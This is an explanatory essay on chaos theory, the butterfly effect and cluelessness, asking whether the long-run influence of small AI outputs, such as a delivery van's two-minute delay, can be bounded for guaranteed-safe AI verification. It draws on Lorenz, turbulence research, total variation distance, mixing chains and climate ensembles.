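# Butterfly effects, cluelessness and whether the long-run influence of small AI outputs can be bounded

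## What does it mean to bound the influence of an output?

In the weather and many other physical systems, two states that begin almost alike move apart until they have no more in common than two random states. This is popularly called the butterfly effect. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Philosophers have a related worry, called cluelessness, that if every act has endless remote effects, perhaps nobody can tell which acts are for the best. Both problems matter to researchers who hope to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, because a proof covers only the variables in the model behind it, while an output (anything the system emits that can affect the world, such as a text, a number or a command)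 may in time change almost everything outside that model. Bounding an output's influence means putting a limit on it, and the first difficulty is to specify what the limit applies to.

### A van, a proof and a gap

Suppose an AI system that schedules deliveries for a parcel firm sends a van out one morning at 9:02 instead of 9:00. Before the van moves, a program produces a proof that the choice is safe. The proof relies on a model of that day's traffic, which includes the roads, signals, other vehicles and people at the crossings, but covers nothing after midnight.

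The design follows *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposed giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how outputs affect the world; for the van, it is the traffic model. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance that the van injures anyone that day. The verifier checks the AI system against the specification, relative to the world model. It may produce a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a limit as computing time grows. Without a world model, a verifier could check properties of the output itself, such as whether the departure time falls within working hours, but not the output's consequences.

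Route planning is a realistic use for these methods. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists transport routing, fleet planning and supply chains among the possible applications. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency dropped a plan to fund specialised models because general-purpose ones improved so fast. Ammann also now thinks it less likely that countries will agree in time to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers", but the programme is still working on the modelling and proof tools.

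In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that bear on the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of overstating them. How much the model must cover therefore depends on the specification. If the specification concerns injuries on one route before midnight, a traffic model may well be enough, and the same paper grants that a world model need not be complete. But the paper's first example of a desirable specification is that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed, which sets no time limit. If the 9:02 departure has anything to do with a storm that harms people forty years later, the storm is a relevant effect and the traffic model has missed it. Dalrymple and colleagues have replies to the objection from chaos, chiefly that a model can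 represent its own uncertainty, but the replies are hard to judge until it is clear what "anything to do with" means.

### Different events, different odds, different value

An output's influence depends on what it is compared with. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of proposals for AI systems that change little, lists what a judgement of impact needs: a default world to compare with (the baseline), a measure, and a model that predicts what the action will do. For the van, the natural baseline is the 9:00 departure. Another candidate is no output at all, with the van still in the depot. Ammann mentions a specification of this kind, an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The choice matters because leaving at 9:02 makes almost no noticeable difference compared with leaving at 9:00, but compared with staying in the depot, it puts a vehicle on the road and parcels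 on doorsteps.

A two-minute delay changes almost nothing at first. A van stops at a red light at 9:02 that it would have passed at 9:00. A cyclist behind it stops too, misses a train, takes the next one and sits beside a stranger who later offers her a job. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), Valadão, Aurell and colleagues asked a couple of generative AI systems to explain the butterfly effect and got much the same story, in which a person leaves home two minutes late, misses a bus and ends up on another path in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) has a grimmer version from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, in which a tiler drops a tile from a roof and it kills a man walking to his business. The man would have lived if he had set out slightly earlier or later.

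The *pathwise difference* is the gap between what happens with the output and what would have happened under the baseline. For the van, it may become enormous. Nobody can observe it, because only one of the two histories takes place. Lorenz made the same point about the atmosphere, saying that whoever disturbs it never learns what it would have done undisturbed.

An insurer who prices accident cover for the whole city would not change any premiums on learning that one van left at 9:02 rather than 9:00. The chance of a fatal crash next year, a flood in ten years or a recession in twenty looks the same either way. A *distributional difference* is a gap between the probabilities of future events given the output and given the baseline, and here it seems to be close to zero. Lorenz drew the same contrast for the weather. He proposed, but did not prove, that tiny disturbances neither raise nor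 lower the frequency of tornadoes over the years, and that at most they may change the order in which tornadoes come.

The *expected-value difference* is the gap in average value, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. It is often large when the distributional difference is large, but not always. Suppose the later departure makes it certain that one driver gets the last parking space in a street and another driver, who needs it equally, does not. The probabilities of who parks there have changed completely, but the expected value is the same. Conversely, raising the probability of a catastrophe by one in a billion makes a tiny distributional difference but may cause a large loss in expected value.

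For safety purposes, the pathwise difference seems the wrong thing to limit. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) argues that an AI system's impact should still count as low if the world ends up importantly different only because the weather is chaotic and any choice alters its starting conditions. *Low impact agency* concludes that an agent should consider only the predictable part of its impact. This is sensible, since a rule against pathwise differences would forbid choosing 9:00 as well as 9:02. But what counts as predictable depends on who is predicting and with what model. In a deterministic world, an observer who knew every detail would assign each future event a probability of zero or one, and for that observer the distributional difference would be just as large as the pathwise one. The insurer is unconcerned partly because it lacks that knowledge. Anyone who claims that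 the odds have not changed therefore needs to specify which variables, and whose probabilities, they mean.

### Total variation distance

Mathematicians have a standard way to turn a distributional difference into a single number. Let P be the probabilities given the 9:02 departure and Q the probabilities given 9:00. The total variation distance is the largest gap in probability that P and Q give to any one event:

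TV(P, Q) = largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

It runs from zero, where the two agree about everything, to one, where some event is certain under P and impossible under Q. Its use here comes from an inequality that links it to expected value. If v is the value of an outcome, then

|expected v under P − expected v under Q| ≤ (largest v − smallest v) × TV(P, Q)

*The Likelihood Encoder for Lossy Source Compression* (2014), a paper on data compression, includes a version of the inequality among its basic tools. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever probability P adds to some outcomes, it takes away from others, and the total amount moved is the total variation distance. The inequality holds because moving that much probability cannot change the average by more than moving all of it from the worst outcome to the best would.

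Some invented numbers for the van show how it works. They describe the worst thing to happen on the route that day.

| Worst event | Harm | Probability if the van leaves at 9:00 | Probability if it leaves at 9:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | £0 | 0.9900 | 0.9899 |
| Minor injury | £10,000 | 0.0090 | 0.0091 |
| Serious injury | £1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The later departure moves 0.0001 of probability from "no injury" to "minor injury", so the total variation distance is 0.0001. The harms span £1,000,000, so the inequality limits the difference in expected harm to £100. The actual difference is £1, because the probability moved between two outcomes with similar harms. *Partially ordered models* (2010), which includes a short proof, notes that the two sides of the inequality are equal when there are only two possible outcomes.

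The inequality gives a bound only if v has a largest and a smallest value. If harms can grow without limit, the right-hand side is infinite. A shift of one in a billion towards an outcome that costs £1,000,000,000,000,000 adds a million pounds of expected harm, and there is always a worse outcome that would add more. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded evaluations from safety specifications, though for another reason. They want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the system has no incentive to keep pushing for more. Excluding unbounded evaluations makes the inequality usable, but the bound can still be large, because a scale that extends to the loss of all future generations may be finite and still so wide that 0.0001 of it is a disaster.

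An upper bound on total variation can also carry over to later times. Let X be the state of the world at midnight, when the traffic model stops, and Y the state a century later. *The Likelihood Encoder for Lossy Source Compression* lists two relevant facts. If Y follows from X by the same probabilistic rule under both options, the distance for X and Y together equals the distance for X alone; and ignoring some variables never increases the distance. The distance for Y therefore cannot exceed the distance for X, even if individual histories diverge widely after midnight. A proof that the distance is 0.0001 at midnight would then show that it is at most 0.0001 throughout the following century.

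The "same probabilistic rule" assumption holds only if X contains everything through which the departure time can affect the future. That includes the firm's dispatch log, which at midnight certainly reads 9:02 under one option and certainly does not under the other. With the log included, the distance is one and the bound rules nothing out. Including the exact motion of the air along the route would probably have the same effect. If X omits such details, the distance becomes tiny, but the assumption may fail, because two cities with identical traffic summaries at midnight can differ in the omitted details, and those details might change the probabilities of what happens next. Whether they do depends on how the world works and can't be determined from the inequality.

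### How fast histories separate

The pathwise difference has a mathematics of its own. A system has sensitive dependence when nearby starting states move apart rapidly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak form, in which some state arbitrarily close to any given one eventually ends up a fixed distance away from it, at whatever speed, from the strong form usually associated with chaos, in which the separation grows exponentially:

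separation(t) = separation(0) × e^(λt)

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate. If λ is positive, the separation doubles over a time of (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

*Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (Duraisamy, 2026) gives exponents of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per day for models of the atmosphere. At 0.3 per day, a disturbance doubles in size every 0.69/0.3, or 2.3, days. Suppose the van's later departure has altered the wind over a region by a millimetre per second. The disturbance has to grow a thousandfold to reach a metre per second, which a weather station would detect. That takes about ten doublings, or 23 days. If the initial disturbance were a thousand times smaller, the growth would take 46 days. Each further thousandfold reduction adds only another 23 days, so making an output smaller is a poor way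 to limit its pathwise effects.

Estimates of the doubling time vary widely. Lorenz gave about three days for the coarse features of the weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found 33 to 37 hours in AI weather models, while *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) cites early simulations that put it at five days. Ten doublings would take about two weeks at the fastest rate and seven weeks at the slowest, so the difference hardly matters for a question about decades.

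The formula needs caution because λ strictly describes infinitesimal separations over infinite time. Real separations grow unevenly, shrink in some regions, and stop growing once they are as large as the system allows. A system with motions of many sizes also has no single growth rate. The same paper on analogues notes that the doubling time falls to minutes for structures the size of a thunderstorm, so the figure for large-scale weather is only an upper limit. Valadão and colleagues link the true exponent of a turbulent flow to its smallest and fastest eddies. Their typical values for wind near the ground give a doubling time of a few thousandths of a second, but that rate applies only while the disturbance is weaker than those eddies. The 23 days therefore illustrate exponential growth and are not a forecast of how a van affects the wind.

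No one has a Lyapunov exponent for missed trains, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people feel that Poincaré's man and the falling tile have nothing to do with chaos. They have a point, because a two-minute delay changed the man's fate in one step, with no exponential growth. The van influences the cyclist in the same way, through only a traffic light and a timetable, and this may change several lives before the air disturbed by the van has any effect on the weather.

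## Does every small disturbance eventually change everything?

A traffic light can pass the van's delay on to a few people on one road, but the van's disturbance of the air could affect everybody if it grows enough to change the weather. Whether it must grow that much, and how soon, depends on which of two results by Lorenz describes the atmosphere.

### Lorenz in 1963 and in 1969

In 1963 Lorenz published a model of three linked equations that became the standard example of chaos. Nearby states in it separate exponentially, so the same growth formula tells a forecaster how far ahead they can see. If δ is the initial error and Δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, then

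forecast length = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

At the growth rate used for the van's disturbance, each thousandfold cut in the initial error adds 23 days to the forecast. This gain stays the same however small the error already is, so a forecaster with good enough instruments could predict as far ahead as they wished.

Many accounts trace the butterfly effect to this model. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) argues that this is a mistake, because the model's three equations do not describe how motions of different sizes affect one another, which was the subject of Lorenz's 1972 butterfly talk. The talk drew on his 1969 technical paper about a fluid with motions of many sizes. In that paper, he proposed that two almost identical states of such a fluid become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a fixed time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of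 the initial error".

Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, explains the result with a sum. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. The observations are perfect, so the only errors come from ignoring everything smaller than a box. A bigger computer allows boxes half the size. The errors now start in smaller motions, but smaller motions are also faster. If errors in them double twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again:

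7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 7 × 2 = 14 days

After three halvings the forecast reaches 13.1 days, and after ten it is within ten minutes of the limit.

The ratio of one half is only an illustration. In the standard theory of turbulence, which Valadão and colleagues use, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to the two-thirds power of its size. Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by 0.63, so the series in brackets adds up to 2.7 and the limit is 19 days. If small motions were no faster than large ones, every halving would add another week and there would be no limit.

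An error of exactly zero is a special case, because a deterministic fluid is then predictable for ever. Palmer compares this with the physicist Michael Berry's joke about eating an apple. The smaller the piece of maggot left in the apple, the more maggot the eater has swallowed, but an apple with no maggot may be good. Physicists call this a singular limit, meaning that what happens as a quantity shrinks towards zero differs from what happens at zero.

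Nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluid flow, have this property. They include viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out the smallest eddies. There are no faster motions below the size of those eddies, so the sum ends there and the 1963 formula applies. Reducing the error further would then lengthen the predictable period again, but only slightly. In wind near the ground, errors that small double so fast that making them a thousand times smaller adds only a few hundredths of a second. An exact version of Lorenz's claim requires viscosity to shrink towards zero. For this reason, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, state it for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

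Palmer linked the question to a famous problem that was then open, whether smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always exist. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has since resolved it with a computer-checked proof that a solution can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down, in a finite time. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a later proof by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, also made with heavy use of AI, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. But a proof that some flow breaks down does not show how ordinary turbulent flows respond to small errors, so Lorenz's claim remains unproved.

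### A gram of matter and an electron

In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel imagined moving a gram of matter by one centimetre, far outside the solar system. This would slightly change the gravitational pull on every gas molecule on Earth. Borel concluded that well within a second the molecules would be following completely different paths.

In a rough version of the argument, the gram is four light years away, about as far as the nearest star beyond the Sun, and the molecules of air are tiny billiard balls. Moving the gram changes its gravitational pull on each molecule. If the change were the same everywhere, all the molecules would shift by the same amount and collide as before, so only the difference between neighbouring molecules matters. That difference pushes a molecule very slightly sideways, relative to its neighbour, before they collide.

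The collisions then magnify the shift. A ball that strikes another slightly off-centre leaves at a slightly different angle, and the error in the angle is roughly the sideways shift divided by the ball's radius. Molecules of air have a radius of about 0.2 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and travel about 70 nanometres between collisions. By the next collision, the sideways shift has therefore grown by a factor of about 70/0.2, or 350. After n collisions,

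sideways shift ≈ first shift × 350ⁿ

Once the shift is larger than a molecule's radius, molecules begin to miss neighbours they would otherwise have hit, and the two histories of the gas have nothing in common at the level of single molecules.

A more extreme version, usually credited to Berry, replaces the gram with one electron at the edge of the observable universe and compares a universe with the electron to one without it. Hammett, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, takes the calculation from a textbook by the astrophysicist T. Padmanabhan and reports an answer of about 60 collisions. The rough method above gives a similar number.

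| | Gram, four light years away, moved one centimetre | Electron, at the edge of the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the pull on a molecule (m/s²) | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹³ |
| Difference between neighbouring molecules (m/s²) | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹²⁶ |
| Sideways shift by the first collision (m) | 10⁻¹⁰⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴⁵ |
| Collisions until the shift exceeds a molecule's radius | 39 | 54 |
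| Time taken (billionths of a second) | 6 | 8 |

The electron's first shift is 10³⁷ times smaller than the gram's, but only 15 more collisions make up the difference. A van running two minutes early or late is a far larger disturbance than either.

These are calculations about an idealised gas, and nobody could check them by experiment. A length of 10⁻¹⁰⁸ metres has no meaning in known physics, and in quantum mechanics molecules do not have exact positions. Quantum uncertainty would ruin a prediction of the molecules' paths well before the electron did. People in the room would not notice a difference either, because the air keeps the same temperature and pressure whichever molecules collide. For the gram to matter to people, something has to amplify the molecular differences until they are large enough to feel.

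### From molecules to the wind

Turbulence may let a tiny disturbance grow until it changes the whole flow. Bandak and colleagues investigated whether thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules, can disturb the largest eddies in a turbulent flow. They used figures typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. In the scaled equations, the noise has a strength of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so researchers normally leave it out.

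No computer can simulate such a flow in full. The Reynolds number, which measures how turbulent a flow is, is about 230 million for this layer of air, while the best full simulations reach about 500. Bandak and colleagues therefore used the Sabra model, which represents motion only at a series of sizes, each half the one before. A single complex number describes the motion at each size, and neighbouring sizes exchange energy in a way that imitates a real fluid. They ran the model many times from exactly the same state, with new random noise each time, and measured how widely the runs spread. In a control without noise, the runs did not spread at all.

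With noise, the smallest eddies became unpredictable first, then the next size up, and so on, like Palmer's series read from right to left. For sizes above about ten centimetres, the time needed to randomise motions of size ℓ was

t = 3.4 × ε^(−1/3) × ℓ^(2/3)

where ε is the rate at which the turbulence turns its energy into heat, here 0.04 m²/s³. The formula gives about two seconds for eddies of ten centimetres, ten seconds for one metre, and 17 minutes for one kilometre, the size at which energy enters the flow. At the size the researchers examined most closely, the runs differed by 10,000 to 100,000 times more than the noise could have achieved directly. Two different kinds of noise also led to the same final probabilities. Physicists call this *spontaneous stochasticity*, meaning randomness that stays the same size even as the noise behind it shrinks towards nothing.

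*Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) describes a similar test on another simplified model, with 128 noisy runs from each of 64 starting states. There too, the times a disturbance takes to spread from each size to the next add up to a finite total, however small the size at which the noise starts.

There is less evidence from fuller models and real fluids. *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence* (2026) cites detailed simulations in which thermal noise alters the smallest motions of a turbulent flow, which supports the first step of the argument. A later review by two members of the Bandak team (Eyink and Goldenfeld 2025, *Beyond chaos*) covers the related prediction that particles carried by turbulence move apart at random. Experiments support this prediction indirectly, but nobody has yet seen the effect in a laboratory flow. Bandak and colleagues leave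 open whether their result holds for the Navier–Stokes equations or for real fluids. They also started from unusually rough states, because from a smooth one they would have had to wait for the roughness to form.

The Sabra model doesn't represent locations either, so it cannot simulate a wing flap in one particular place. Valadão and colleagues came as close as the model allows by disturbing only its smallest motions. The disturbance shrank sharply before it grew, and thermal noise limited how far it shrank. A real butterfly's push on the air may likewise fade into the motion of the molecules within moments. If the world is deterministic, the butterfly's influence remains, because the molecules now move in a different pattern. On Bandak and colleagues' account, that pattern determines what the wind does 17 minutes later.

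If the jostling is partly random, as quantum mechanics is usually taken to imply, the comparison becomes less clear. The same van could leave at 9:00 twice, from exactly the same starting state, and different weather would follow each time. There would be no single history that "would have happened" under the baseline, and the pathwise difference would compare one random draw with another. *Boundaries of chaos and determinism in the cosmos* (Neyrinck, Genel and Stücker, 2022) lists ways quantum events could reach everyday life. For example, radioactive decay and cosmic rays cause mutations, and cosmic rays may also seed clouds.

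### From the wind to who is born

A disturbance takes days to grow from a kilometre-wide eddy to a storm system. Palmer puts the average limit for predicting day-to-day weather at around two weeks. If that is right, the van's delay would change the weather in its own region within weeks and the weather everywhere else perhaps within a month or two, though all of this is inferred from models.

Weather affects when people do things. Rain slows traffic, a warm evening keeps people outdoors, and a storm cancels flights. These effects are easy to observe, but no one has measured how many meetings a changed week of weather creates or prevents. Some meetings have large consequences. The cyclist who caught the later train might marry the stranger she sat beside and have children who would not have existed without the van.

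A delay can also lead the same couple to have a different child. A man typically releases a hundred million sperm or more at a time. Each carries one chromosome from each of his 23 pairs, which allows about 8.4 million (2²³) combinations. The pairs also exchange segments, which allows many more, so practically no two sperm are genetically alike. If a couple conceives a minute later, or one of them moves a little differently, a different sperm will probably fertilize the egg. The egg itself would usually be the same within a given month, so the two possible children would be more alike genetically than ordinary siblings. But they would still be different people, and half the time one would be a boy and the other a girl.

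The number of sperm and the shuffling of chromosomes are well established, but the claim that a minute is enough to change which child is conceived is an inference. It is hard to test because each conception happens only once. Differences between siblings are not evidence about minutes, because siblings usually come from different eggs, released months or years apart. The inference is still strong, since it would fail only if the same sperm out of a hundred million tended to fertilize the egg despite small changes in timing and movement, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

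If so, the different weather everywhere would shift the timing of almost everyone's day by at least a few seconds. Almost every child conceived after that would be a different child. Within about a year of the van's departure, most newborns would be people who would not have existed if it had left at 9:00.

### Two objections

Not everyone accepts that small disturbances have such effects. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that society should refuse any action that carries a risk of global ruin unless there is scientific near-certainty that it is safe. They reject the objection that this principle would forbid everything because, through the butterfly effect, even scratching one's nose could end life on Earth. They call this objection the "Butterfly in China" fallacy and give two arguments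 against it.

Taleb and colleagues first argue from physics that classical chaos belongs to systems with a few variables, whereas the Earth has an enormous number of small-scale variables for every large-scale one. They conclude that not every flap can cause a hurricane, that perhaps none can, and that small disturbances matter only where special conditions amplify them. This fits badly with the work on turbulence. Lorenz's 1963 model has only three variables, and in it, making the initial error small enough can delay its large effects for as long as one likes. In his 1969 fluid and in the Sabra model, tiny errors reach the large scales so soon because there are many small, fast variables. Taleb and colleagues could answer that the fluid and Sabra models are simplified, and that nobody has confirmed the effect in real air.

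The second argument is that nature has gone through trillions of small variations and life has survived them. This is good evidence that an act like scratching one's nose is very unlikely to end life, since otherwise life would probably have ended long ago. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if life had ended, but it still supports the view that nose-scratching needs no special precautions. It has no bearing on whether a scratch changes which storms occur or who is born, because life could survive equally well with or without those changes.

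Dale Durran and Mark Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, accept Lorenz's multi-scale picture but argue that butterflies have no practical importance. Using a version of his 1969 model, they found that an initial error of a given absolute size harms a forecast about equally whether it lies in small motions or large ones. Large weather systems contain far more energy than small eddies, so a tiny percentage error in a large system does as much damage as getting the small ones completely wrong. Forecasters can never eliminate such errors in the large systems, and a butterfly adds nothing noticeable to the errors already there.

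An experiment that Palmer describes supports this. Tobias Selz and George Craig compared pairs of forecasts whose starting points differed by about as much as the uncertainty in real observations. At small scales the forecasts were already about as different as they could be, so the growth in the differences came from the large scales. When they made the initial differences a thousand times smaller, rapid growth from the small scales dominated in physics-based models, as Lorenz had predicted, but an AI weather model did not reproduce it.

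Durran and Gingrich are probably right about forecasting, then, but the van raises a different question. A forecaster compares a prediction with the weather that follows, and the prediction contains many errors larger than a butterfly's effect. The two histories behind a pathwise difference differ only in the delay and its consequences, so no larger error can hide the delay's effect.

### What a small disturbance cannot do

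Even if Lorenz was right about the atmosphere, damping is one thing that limits what the van can change. A swinging pendulum with friction comes to rest in the same place however hard someone pushed it. Human arrangements often work the same way. A cyclist who usually waits five minutes on the platform will still catch her usual train after a two-minute delay. But damping prevents lasting change only if it works on every route by which the delay could spread.

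Much of the universe is not chaotic. Neyrinck and colleagues copied a simulation of the cosmos partway through, moved each particle in the copy by about the smallest distance the computer could register, and ran both versions forward. Inside the clumps of dark matter where galaxies form, matching particles ended up many thousands of light years apart. In the voids between galaxies, which fill more than half the universe, they separated far less, and the researchers attribute that separation mainly to the stretching of space rather than to chaos. The arrangement of matter on the largest scales also follows closely from conditions soon after the Big Bang.

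Distance also limits how soon a disturbance can have an effect. A disturbance in the air travels no faster than sound, about 340 metres per second, so it needs at least 16 hours to reach the opposite side of the Earth. Light, radio and gravity could cover the same distance in about a fifteenth of a second, and nothing travels faster. Forty years after the van leaves, its departure time can have made no difference to anything more than forty light years away. Borel used Newton's theory, which treats gravity as instantaneous. The effect of moving his gram would actually take four years to arrive, but the molecules would then diverge from their original paths just as quickly.

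The most important limit is saturation, when two histories stop moving apart because they are already as different as two random draws. Suppose the wind at a weather station varies around its average with a standard deviation of 4 metres per second. The root-mean-square difference between two unrelated days is then √2 × 4, or about 5.7 metres per second. The wind with the van's delay and the wind without it will eventually differ by that much on average, but no more. Hammett makes the same point about New York, where no number of butterflies flapping their wings will bring snow in July. They might bring six rainy days that month instead of seven, or move the rain from the 30th to the 28th.

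Saturation is reassuring about the weather because long records show what an ordinary July looks like. Human history has happened only once, so no comparable record shows how far apart two versions of it could end up.

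## If histories diverge, do the odds change as well?

Two histories can differ on almost half of all days while the chance of a storm on any given day is nearly the same in both. A toy weather model with invented numbers shows how.

### A two-state weather chain

Suppose every day is either calm or stormy. After a calm day, the chance that the next day is stormy is 0.3. After a stormy day, the chance that the next day is calm is 0.2. If today's chance of a storm is p, tomorrow's is therefore

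0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Now suppose the van's delay somehow raises the chance of a storm on one day from 40% to 50%.

| Days later | Chance of a storm if the van left at 9:00 | Chance if it left at 9:02 | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 5 |
| 2 | 55% | 57.5% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 57.5% | 58.75% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 59.98% | 59.99% | 0.01 |

The gap halves every day, and both chances approach 60%. Because there are only two possible states, the gap equals the total variation distance. Mathematicians call a system *mixing* if the effect of its starting odds fades in this way, and the shrinking of the gap is known as washing out.

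The same chain can be run by tossing a fair coin each night. If it lands heads, tomorrow's weather repeats today's. If it lands tails, tomorrow's weather is drawn afresh, with a 60% chance of a storm. The starting day stops mattering at the first tails, so it still matters after ten nights only if all ten tosses land heads, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

The histories themselves do not become more alike. If they run independently, one is stormy and the other calm on 48% of days (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), however long they continue. If both used the same coin tosses and draws, they would become identical at the first tails and stay that way. But in a chaotic atmosphere the van also disturbs the molecules that the coin represents, so there is no reason to expect the histories to merge.

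*Linear Response and Optimal Fingerprinting for Nonautonomous Systems* (Lucarini, 2026) gives a general condition for this kind of forgetting. Each step must multiply the total variation distance between any two starting distributions by no more than a fixed factor below one, which is 0.5 in the weather chain. The rules may vary from day to day, as they do with the seasons. The odds then keep changing, but they still end up the same whatever the starting odds were. Some systems fail the condition, such as a chain with two states that it cannot leave, and their odds always depend on where they started.

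### Where the difference goes

Unlike the weather chain, whose rules include chance, the classical laws of motion are deterministic, so each exact state of the air leads to only one later state. They are also reversible, so no two states lead to the same one. The total variation distance therefore never shrinks if the description includes every detail. If an event on the first day has probabilities ten points apart under the two options, the states it leads to on any later day make up an event whose probabilities are also ten points apart.

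Two coins can illustrate where the gap goes. The first represents the weather, and the second, which is fair, represents the molecules of the air. The first coin has a 50% chance of showing heads under the baseline and a 60% chance with the van's delay. The law of motion is that the first coin is turned over whenever the second shows heads. Afterwards, the first coin has a 50% chance of showing heads under both options, so someone who looks only at the weather finds no difference. But the chance that the two coins show different faces is 50% under the baseline and 60% with the delay, so the ten-point gap is now in the relation between the coins.

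Looking only at the first coin is an example of coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few large-scale variables and ignoring the finer detail. Here the coarse-grained gap has fallen to zero, but the gap at full detail is still ten points. Applying the rule again restores the first coin and brings the coarse-grained gap back. Noise prevents this. If someone tosses the second coin again before reapplying the rule, the gap disappears for good, even for an observer who sees both coins.

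Whether an effect washes out therefore depends on the level of description. The van may eventually stop affecting the odds of a storm even if it never stops affecting the odds of some exact arrangement of molecules. In practice, nobody could recover the van's effect from the molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that randomness from coarse-graining reflects only what an observer can know, since the underlying equations remain deterministic. Proposals that measure an AI system's impact by coarse-grained quantities also depend on the level of description.

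A coarse description can also exaggerate how fast the effect of a system's starting state fades. Lucarini, Santos Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Linking Free and Forced Fluctuations via Koopmanism*, added a little noise to Lorenz's 1963 model and divided its possible states into cubes. They then treated movement from cube to cube as a chain, like the one for calm and stormy days. The effect of the starting state faded faster in the chain than in the original model, because grouping different states in one cube erases differences that would otherwise have lasted longer. Smaller cubes reduced the error.

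### A box of gas

Even in a chaotic system, some large-scale quantities stay correlated with their earlier values for a long time. A question on the forum LessWrong, *is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds*, concerns a one-metre cube holding one mole of argon, or about 6 × 10²³ atoms. A forecaster knows every atom's position and velocity, except that one atom's position is off by a ten-billionth of a metre in an unknown direction. Can the forecaster still tell which half of the box will hold more atoms 20 seconds later?

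The person who asked thought the answer was no, because each atom collides with others millions of times. A friend expected the forecaster to be right more than 99.999% of the time. The replies didn't settle the matter. One respondent used a published Lyapunov exponent to estimate that the error in the atoms' positions would reach its maximum within about a tenth of a second. Others suggested that faint standing sound waves, which a single atom hardly affects, might last long enough to help the forecaster.

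Slight temperature differences would also help the forecaster. At equal pressure, the cooler half of the box holds more atoms, and heat takes about two minutes to even out across a metre of gas this thin. For perfectly reflecting walls, a rough calculation that includes both effects puts the forecaster's accuracy near 80%. If that is right, both of them were wrong. The positions of the atoms become unpredictable almost immediately, but the balance between the two halves depends on the starting state for much longer.

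### Climate simulations that begin almost identically

Because nobody can rerun the Earth's atmosphere, climate scientists use a *large ensemble*, in which they run one climate model many times from almost the same starting point. *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015) reports 30 runs of a model of the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. In 28 of them, the only change from the first run was to the air temperatures on 1 January 1920, by around 10⁻¹⁴ of a degree, about the size of the computer's rounding errors. Every run then continued to 2100 with the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences, including high emissions after 2005.

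Within weeks, the starting conditions no longer helped predict the state of the atmosphere, and the runs went on to have noticeably different regional climates. Between 1979 and 2012, winters on the US East Coast warmed by about 3 degrees in one run and cooled by about as much in another. Global averages differed far less, with every run warming by about 5 degrees by 2100 and a spread of 0.4 degrees. The amount of variation was also stable. In most regions, 34-year winter temperature trends varied about as much from run to run as they did within a long simulation of the pre-industrial climate.

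The ensemble is good evidence that a tiny disturbance can make one run differ greatly from another. It is weaker evidence that the disturbance changes the odds, because climate scientists usually assume that the runs are equally likely draws from one distribution. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026), for example, makes this assumption about a Canadian ensemble, starting five years after the last disturbance.

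A direct test would compare disturbed runs with undisturbed ones. Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, did this in a much simpler model, with eight large-scale variables and 256 small-scale ones. They ran the model once from each of 300 starting states, then 20 more times from each with small random disturbances. The disturbed runs separated exponentially for the equivalent of about ten days and stopped separating after 15 to 20. The averages of the disturbed and undisturbed sets were nearly indistinguishable, and their variances largely overlapped.

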